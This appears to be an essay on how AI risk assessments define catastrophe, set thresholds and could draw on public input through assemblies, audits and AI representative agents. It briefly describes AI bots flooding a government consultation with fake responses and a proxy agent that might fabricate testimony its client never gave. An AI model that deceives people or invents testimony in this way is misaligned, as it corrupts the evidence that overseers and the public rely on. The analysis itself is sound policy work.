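Assessors have to define an AI catastrophe before they can estimate the chance of one. Saeri and colleagues' definition included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order, as examples. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe under the first definition but might not be under the second.

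Assessors then choose which scenarios to study. At a 2025 AI summit in Paris, the British government's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a discussion with AI companies and specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants noted that companies often concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act by themselves. They warned against groupthink, since people with other expertise or values might put different risks first. A company that can run only ten tests and uses them all on weapons has already made a judgement about which risks matter most.

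The participants also discussed capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company says it will add safeguards. They acknowledged that these thresholds involve value judgements and that a precise number can hide those judgements.

Suppose a company tests 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. With a low cut-off, the test flags nine of the dangerous models and 27 of the safe ones. With a high cut-off, it flags six of the dangerous models and nine of the safe ones. The low cut-off catches three more dangerous models but causes 18 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a dangerous model is more than six times as bad as restricting a safe one. Whoever picks the cut-off makes that value judgment, perhaps without noticing, and a reader who learns only that a model passed can't tell what the judgment was.

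The laboratory trial with 153 beginners raises the same problem. Researchers usually accept about a 5% chance of a false alarm, but this trial had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. A government that feared engineered diseases more than needless restrictions might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real effects. The researchers reported the figures needed to make that choice, but a headline that reads "AI made no significant difference" leaves them out.

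### What specialists think about who should decide

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists who should set limits of this kind (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people, mostly from a network of experts that advises the OECD, and 166 took part. Participants rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

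On average, they firmly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and were mildly against leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were also asked who should provide input:

| Source of input | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
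| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The specialists wanted to hear from the public, but not as much as from the companies whose products the limits would restrict, even though they agreed very strongly that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54). Some participants warned that members of the public often know too little about the technology to give useful input. That is a good reason to doubt the public's opinion of a virology test, but not its opinion of how many deaths are too many. The ratings don't separate these two kinds of input.

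The specialists gave moderate support to basing limits on expert opinion (0.63), on limits in other industries (0.61) or on a comparison of costs and benefits (0.59). They were neutral about basing them on risks people already accept in daily life, such as driving (−0.02). The survey offered only these four options, so it doesn't show what the specialists would have thought of asking people directly.

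Schuett and colleagues also analysed a public consultation, which was open to anyone with an internet connection. Only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. The first question was which publications they had found useful, and they recommended 79 sources, including 37 academic papers. Most members of the public could not have answered that question, so the participants probably already worked on AI or followed it closely. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

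One participant, writing about estimating risk, said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". If that is true, experts can't simply give the public a value of *p* to compare with its own threshold.

### Cremer and Kemp, and their critics

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, applied a similar criticism to the whole study of human extinction. Both worked at research centres for the subject, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge. They argued that the field had grown out of a "techno-utopian approach" made up of three beliefs: that technology could give our descendants far better lives than we have, that a future with more total well-being is better, and that making such a future possible matters more than almost anything else. They thought few people in the world held all three.

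These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include extinction and a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Readers can also misunderstand such definitions. Toby Ord, another philosopher, estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, and journalists repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction, although his definition also includes permanent collapse and lasting tyranny.

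Someone with Bostrom's view might consider a permanent ban on advanced AI half as bad as extinction. C would then be half of L, and the ban would make sense only if the chance of extinction was above 50%. But the same person could easily support a ten-year pause, because ten years is a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years. So even when researchers state their values openly, readers still have to work out which policy those values favour.

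Cremer and Kemp accepted that any risk analysis will be partly subjective, but they still favored separating facts from values. They wanted researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, and to state their definitions and assumptions precisely.

In a post called *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how colleagues had reacted to the paper. One commenter replied that the paper tried to cover too much and often made claims without arguing for them. The commenter also said it ignored the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, not settle them. The point about future generations is still serious for a paper about representation, since people alive today may favour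 their own interests just as researchers may favour their own theories.

Cremer also wrote that some senior researchers had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared offending the field's funders. Several funders replied publicly that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. But if researchers keep quiet because they think, even mistakenly, that speaking up will cost them funding, experts will seem to agree about the facts more than they do. Anyone who leaves the facts to experts therefore needs a way to hear from those who disagree.

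### When participation narrows the choice

Involving the public doesn't guarantee that a government will consider more options. Andy Stirling, who studies technology policy at the University of Sussex, argued in 2008 that both expert analysis and public participation can "open up" a decision or "close it down". They close it down when they produce a single recommendation and hide the assumptions behind it, and open it up when they show how the best option depends on those assumptions.

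The table of release and restrict decisions is a small example of opening up, and it needs no public participation. The assembly in Snohomish County did the opposite in one respect, because its question excluded the option of not using AI at all. DemocracyNext makes a related complaint that AI companies running their own public consultations choose the questions and often leave out the most important ones. A company could hold an excellent assembly on how its chatbot should talk to people and never ask whether it should build a more powerful one.

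Opening up also has a drawback. A government has to choose something, and if a report offers it a dozen recommendations that each depend on different assumptions, officials can pick the one they already wanted. They would at least have to say which assumptions they had accepted.

### Does a right to decide bring knowledge with it?

If value judgements affect every step of an assessment, specialists have no special authority to make all of them, and the public has a good claim to a say. It doesn't follow that the public knows something about the risk that specialists don't. A patient may refuse an operation because a 2% chance of dying is too high for her. The surgeon should respect her decision, but it is not evidence that the chance is higher than 2%.

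Cremer and Kemp argue that decisions about extinction should be more democratic because humanity's future belongs to everyone, democracies are less likely to adopt extreme measures, and diverse groups judge more accurately. Only the third reason is about knowledge. To support it, they rely largely on Hong and Page's theorem and Landemore's use of it, but neither shows that an assembly would judge AI risk better than specialists. Price draws on Douglas's argument about the consequences of error but still advises people to listen to experts.

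Mixing values into the probability can also distort a decision. Suppose an assessor believes that *p* is 2% but finds the disaster so frightening that she reports 6% to be safe. An official whose threshold is 5% will restrict the model, unaware that her values have influenced his decision. He would have released it if she had reported 2%.

Outsiders can have good grounds for doubting an expert's number without knowing more about the subject. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the calculation gives 1 in a million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the probability would be 1 in 100 if it did. Then

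p ≈ 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

which is 11 times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Anyone can ask how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong. Finding the flaw usually takes somebody who knows about the step that contains it.

People's values can lead them to ask about things that specialists have overlooked. Councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who cared about their crowded neighbourhoods, asked what an escaped microbe would do in a city. Similarly, an assembly member whose father depends on a ventilator might ask how long hospitals could cope if an AI-assisted attack cut off the power. An assessor who had never considered hospitals would then have reason to call the engineer who tests their generators.

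## How could public input enter an actual AI risk assessment?

An engineer's knowledge of hospital generators changes a risk assessment only if somebody calls him, checks what he says and corrects the calculation. Many plans for involving the public in AI stop well short of that. The Odyssean Institute's *why most efforts towards democratic ai fall short* criticizes many advocates for treating public governance of AI as a cure-all "without clear mechanisms or authority". The institute, which designs ways to make decisions about global risks, and several other groups have plans of their own. These plans differ in what they collect from people, who checks it, and which decision it can affect.

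### Alternating analysis and discussion

The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), written to advise US federal agencies, proposes an "analytic-deliberative process" that still fits the problem of bringing public input into AI risk assessment well. The report says that citizens without technical expertise may "have essential information". Analysis means answering factual questions with methods that specialists accept, such as experiments and statistics. Deliberation means discussion among specialists, officials and the people with an interest in the decision. The participants decide together what to analyse, then discuss the results and may ask for further analysis.

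The committee thought people knew that discussion could help with conflicts of values but had neglected how much it could help them understand the risk itself (National Academies).

Suppose a power company wants AI agents to operate the switches on a regional grid, with a human operator approving every order. A faulty or hijacked agent might black out the region for weeks, but only if an operator approved its orders. The company, its staff, officials and residents first discuss what to assess. They might add, for example, the risk that nobody will remember how to run the grid by hand. Analysts then estimate the chance of a blackout:

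P(blackout) = P(agent gives a dangerous order) × P(operator approves it, given that it is dangerous)

The analysts assume that operators would approve 5% of dangerous orders. At the next meeting, someone doubts this figure, so the analysts test it. Everyone then discusses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The National Academies committee didn't want all this for every decision. It said agencies can use standard procedures for large classes of routine decisions with narrow effects, but the decision to treat something as routine needs broad discussion. This would be hard to apply to AI because it's hard to tell in advance which updates will have narrow effects. The power company could hardly hold a meeting about every small update to its agents, but the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic probably looked small before its release.

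### One doubt, from interview to test

Suppose the person who doubts the 5% approves payments that an AI agent prepares for an insurance company. She says that staff will stop checking a reliable system, and her evidence is that she stopped checking one herself.

An interviewer should talk to her alone before the group discusses anything, since groups tend to neglect facts that only one member knows. The interviewer writes down her words and then asks what she has seen. She approves about 200 payments a day. In her first week she opened every file, but by the third month only the large ones, and her colleagues work the same way. She has found two mistakes in a year. These are observations, but her claim about grid operators is a prediction. The interviewer leaves her employer's name out of the notes because she could lose her job for admitting that she doesn't open every file.

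Next, the assessors find the number her claim would change, which is the 5%. They turn the claim into a testable hypothesis that operators who have seen only correct orders for four weeks will approve more dangerous orders than operators who regularly see faulty ones.

Psychologists would not be surprised if she were right. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The insurance worker reports that something similar happens to people approving an AI agent's work, and roughly how long it takes to develop. Without her account, assessors who knew the research might have assumed that trained operators were an exception.

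The assessors can start with a quick check of approval times. If an order takes 20 seconds to read and operators usually approve it in four, they aren't reading it in full. An experienced operator may still recognise a familiar order at a glance and notice a strange one, so the assessors also need an experiment to test whether operators catch strange orders.

The assessors recruit 120 operators, probably from several companies, and put them on a training simulator so that no planted order can reach the real grid. For four weeks, about one in every 20 orders is faulty for a randomly chosen half of the operators, and the other half see no faulty orders. Then every operator gets one dangerous order in the middle of an ordinary shift. With 60 people in each group, the assessors have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 70% in the share who catch it.

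Suppose 54 of the 60 operators who were used to faults (90%) catch the dangerous order, compared with 39 of the 60 who were not (65%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 39 percentage points. Operators of a reliable system would then approve about 35% of dangerous orders rather than 5%, making a blackout by this route seven times as likely. The experiment would also suggest regularly planting faulty orders in operators' daily work as a remedy, just as airport security systems already add pictures of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

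If the two groups did equally well, the insurance worker could still be right about her own office. Grid operators train for longer and know the consequences of a mistake, so her experience might not apply to them.

Finally, the assessors write to her, explaining what they took her to mean, how they tested it, what they found and which number they changed. This is both polite and a further check. She might reply that she stopped reading only after her manager doubled the number of payments she had to approve, whereas the simulator let operators take as long as they liked. The assessors would then have a new hypothesis, about workload.

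### The Odyssean process

*The Odyssean Process* (Odyssean Institute, 2023) proposes a method with three parts. In horizon scanning, experts look for emerging risks and list the main uncertainties. In a citizens' assembly, about 100 people discuss what they value and what might be done. The third part, modelling for "decision making under deep uncertainty", is used to look for a policy that works tolerably well in many possible futures, rather than the best one for the most likely future.

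For example, suppose that running the grid with AI agents alone would cost $1 billion if they worked and $50 billion if they failed. Keeping crews who can run it by hand would cost $3 billion if the agents worked and $6 billion if they failed. Keeping the crews costs less on average if the chance of failure is above about 4%. If experts can't agree whether that chance is 1% or 20%, a cautious planner may keep the crews because that plan would cost at most $6 billion.

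When the institute posted its proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first commenter, MathiasKB, asked for a concrete problem the method could solve and gave the colour of a new metro line as an example. The institute sketched how the method might apply to the metro but said it was meant for much harder problems, such as existential risks. The institute didn't want to pick one use, because it thought the method would work for many.

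Another commenter, alexherwix, worried that ordinary members of an assembly couldn't check a sophisticated statistical model, so whoever controlled it could quietly overrule them. In older forms of deliberation, such as Germany's planning cells, members can follow every step and check one another. He suggested letting the assembly supervise the modelling or hear from several rival teams.

The Odyssean Institute replied that the public would deliberate alone first, so that the experts' findings didn't shape people's values, and would then help decide what the model should look for. Members would learn about the models' limits, and the assembly would make the final decision. This process protects members' values from expert influence, but it is less effective at protecting members from a mistaken model. Rival modelling teams would give more protection against such errors, because members who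 all rely on one model can all make the same mistake, as they can when they share a briefing.

The longest objections came from JamesN. He thought that officials often consult people badly because they lack time rather than a method, and that a crisis such as Covid calls for fast decisions. The institute answered that an assembly takes a few months, that modelling can happen at the same time, and that the purpose is to have a plan ready before the crisis. This answer is convincing for planning how to run a grid without its AI agents, but less so for assessing a particular model, which its developer may replace before the assembly finishes.

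JamesN also doubted that the subject suited an assembly, arguing that assemblies had done well on abortion, but that abortion is largely a moral question. Britain gives the public a large say in planning decisions, and local objections often defeat building that would benefit many other people. The institute replied that deciding who is vulnerable and what to protect first is a moral question too, and that several rounds with experts and models would help members see costs that fall on others. Both points may be right, but they don't show that an assembly improves the factual side of an assessment. When JamesN asked for past decisions that the process had improved, the institute said nobody had yet combined all three of its parts.

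Modellers could include the insurance worker's claim in this process by varying the share of dangerous orders that operators approve from 5% to 50% and checking whether the best plan changes. This would show how much her claim matters if it is true, but somebody would still have to test whether it is true.

The Odyssean Institute began the first full trial, which is about AI, in February 2026 with foresight exercises by experts on AI risk. It scheduled a national citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom to finish in November. Because the experts went first, assembly members could deliberate independently only if the organisers initially withheld the experts' findings.

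### An assembly to set the pace

Landemore, the Yale theorist who wants representatives chosen by lot, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, have proposed a different role for citizens. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argued that a global citizens' assembly could help slow the development of the most advanced AI. Their starting point was that many people in the industry want to slow down but fear that their rivals won't.

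They compare this to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Suppose two countries would each gain 4 from slowing down together, 2 from racing whatever the other does, and 0 from slowing down alone. A country that thinks the other will slow down with probability *q* can expect 4*q* from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down if *q* is above one half. Nobody needs to force it to slow down if somebody can convince it that the other country will too.

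Landemore and Tang say this takes both verification and a witness whom every side believes. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Landemore and Tang welcome this as a start on verification, but argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and judge by limits the companies set can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

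The assembly would mainly supply trust. It would still depend on evaluators, because it couldn't check whether a company was secretly training a new model. It might help most by taking over the decisions for which a company's own evaluators are least credible, such as choosing the evaluators and deciding how much risk is too much.

The argument also depends on the payoffs. If racing while the other side slows down were worth 5 to a country, it would do better by racing, whatever the other side did, and no witness could change that. President Trump seems to see AI this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". It also collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should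 slow down. An assembly that recommended slowing down would therefore tell the American government little about its own public that it couldn't already learn from these polls.

### The Citizens' Track and community audits

Another group of campaigners proposes, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies and colleagues, 2026), that communities around the world hold assemblies on AI. The organisers of UN talks and AI summits would create "docking points", where they would commit to considering and responding to the assemblies' findings. Funders would pay for the local assemblies and the links between them.

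The campaigners launched the white paper in July 2026 alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A case book published with it covers more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the previous five years, with over 200,000 participants, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*. But most of these projects have probably lacked a decision-maker who has to respond to them, and docking points could help with that.

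Davies and colleagues mostly promise legitimacy, but they also claim that evidence about AI lags behind its effects and misses much of the world's population. Their idea of a "community audit" might help fill this gap. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the campaign group Connected by Data, likewise calls for attention to both official audits in which the public takes part and audits that communities run themselves. Grid operators, for example, could audit approvals at their own company if they could see the records. A community would find it much harder to audit a model that nobody outside the developer has used.

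An earlier report, Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out five templates:

- citizens review AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly discusses AI
- organisers hold a series of dialogues in different parts of the world
- people contribute through technology designed to combine many views
- assemblies on other subjects add AI to their agenda.

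The first option is the most promising for a risk assessment because members would have a document whose assumptions they could question, which past panels on AI have lacked. The last could also be useful, since an assembly on energy might include people who have worked on a grid and could speak specifically about handing it over to AI.

### Sending an AI agent instead

In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago proposed a way to involve far more people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, they gave each person an AI agent that interviewed them and then argued on their behalf with other people's agents, while another AI system drafted the policy. Such agents could join more discussions than anyone has time for. They could also discuss technical subjects that take people a long time to learn, and confidential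 information that companies and governments can't share with everybody.

The researchers tested the idea with 746 Americans, who each took part in dividing a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent spoke for the person. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the policy by itself. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 with the single model.

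Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ratings out of 10, the agents closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap. The direct discussion was also not a real citizens' assembly, since each participant talked only with AI agents.

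An earlier experiment, which used AI agents to simulate people, revealed problems that a real assembly would have to solve. Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. Agents built on Claude had more influence than the others, and those built on Mistral had less. Someone who knew how to instruct an agent could therefore get more than a fair share of the budget.

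In another trial, the researchers asked the agents to write policies in words, and they agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Such quick agreement would be a bad sign if the goal were to find mistakes. If the insurance worker's agent were that agreeable, it might accept the 5% without mentioning her doubts.

Such an agent could report something that nobody had written down if the person mentioned it in the interview. For example, the insurance worker might tell her agent that she had stopped opening files, which nobody else may have known. But the agent can't observe her office, and like a human interviewer it will miss anything she doesn't think to say, including tacit knowledge.

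The agent might also fill gaps in the interview with guesses. Language models are trained on research about people who trust machines too much, so an agent could argue convincingly that office workers stop checking a machine's work, even if its client never said so. Assessors might then mistake an old finding for new testimony. To prevent this, they could require the agent to cite a line in the interview for every factual claim, and call the person before relying on the claim.

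Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction, fairness and influence, but not whether new facts from participants reached the final policy. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a relevant fact before the interview and counting how often the policy reflected it.

### Which designs look for knowledge?

| Design | What it takes in | Who checks it | What it could change | What it mainly seeks |
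|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic-deliberative process | Facts, objections and values | Analysts | The assessment and the decision based on it | Both knowledge and legitimacy |
| Odyssean process | Experts' forecasts, citizens' values and ideas | Experts and modellers | Long-term plans | Knowledge from experts, mostly legitimacy from citizens |
| Global pacing assembly | Evaluators' reports, citizens' judgements | Evaluators | The speed of AI development | Legitimacy |
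| Citizens' Track assemblies | Communities' experience and priorities | The bodies that receive them | International rules | Mostly legitimacy |
| Community audit | Records and experience of a system in use | Auditors | How an organisation uses the system | Knowledge |
| AI agents for each person | Interviews | Nobody in particular | Company or government policy | Mostly legitimacy |

An assembly on how fast AI should develop should be representative of the people the result will affect, but a study of how often operators check their orders only needs to include operators.

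### Secrets, deadlines and money

Companies have reasons to keep their assessments secret, since the documents may reveal how a model works or how to get around its safeguards. Assessors can often ask about an assumption without showing the document. For example, asking "How many of the orders you approve do you read?" reveals nothing confidential. But outsiders can't object to an assumption they have never heard of, so companies should also publish a list of their main assumptions with the sensitive details removed. An AI agent might also help by reading the full assessment inside the company and comparing it with its client's interview, as long as it couldn't send anything back to the client.

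Information about biological weapons is more dangerous. Assessors can limit the danger by dividing a possible attack into steps and asking each person about only one. A purchasing clerk can explain who checks orders without learning which orders would worry a virologist. Her answer might still help an attacker if it became public, so assessors could follow the practice of computer security researchers, who usually report a software flaw to the people who can fix it before publishing it.

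Speed matters most after an accident, when there is no time to recruit anybody. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a one-day event with 99 people in the spring of 2026 that led to a call for a standing assembly on AI in the United Kingdom. A standing assembly would already have members who know the basics. For factual questions, a standing list of practitioners would be even faster. If 50 grid operators had agreed in advance to take calls, an assessor could interview 20 of them within two days.

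*Understanding Risk* accepted that concerns about cost were legitimate and recommended matching the process to the decision (National Academies). For a rough estimate of whether the experiment with grid operators is worth its cost, suppose it costs $300,000 and has a 1 in 5 chance of persuading the company to add a safeguard. If the safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion blackout by 1 in 10,000, it would save an average of $5 million a year. The experiment is then worth about $1 million in its first year, before subtracting the likely cost of the safeguard. If no result could change what the company does, the experiment isn't worth paying for, even if the insurance worker is right.

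Sponsors can steer a deliberation by choosing its question and its experts, so somebody else should choose the question, and critics of the sponsor should choose some of the experts. Campaigners have interests too. The Citizens' Track on AI website lists Connected by Data and the Odyssean Institute as supporters, and groups like these might well run the assemblies that the campaign wants others to fund. The campaigners may be right that assemblies work, but whoever evaluates the assemblies should have no stake in the result.

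Open consultations are vulnerable to a cruder kind of capture, through fake responses. The Week in Data's *Trust issues* describes a 2023 British government consultation that included a question on banning disposable vapes. Officials identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, most of them from AI bots that opposed the ban. Nearly 80% of the genuine respondents supported restrictions. If everyone had answered that question and nobody had noticed the fraud, support would have appeared to be about 19%.

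Choosing members by lot keeps bots out of an assembly. Asking the public for facts is also somewhat protected from bots, because assessors test a claim rather than count how many people make it. But 90,000 invented reports about tired grid operators would still bury the few real ones. Assessors could ask each person to prove where they work, but that would discourage anyone who feared for their job from reporting. A trade union could solve this by confirming that a report came from a real operator without telling the assessors which one.
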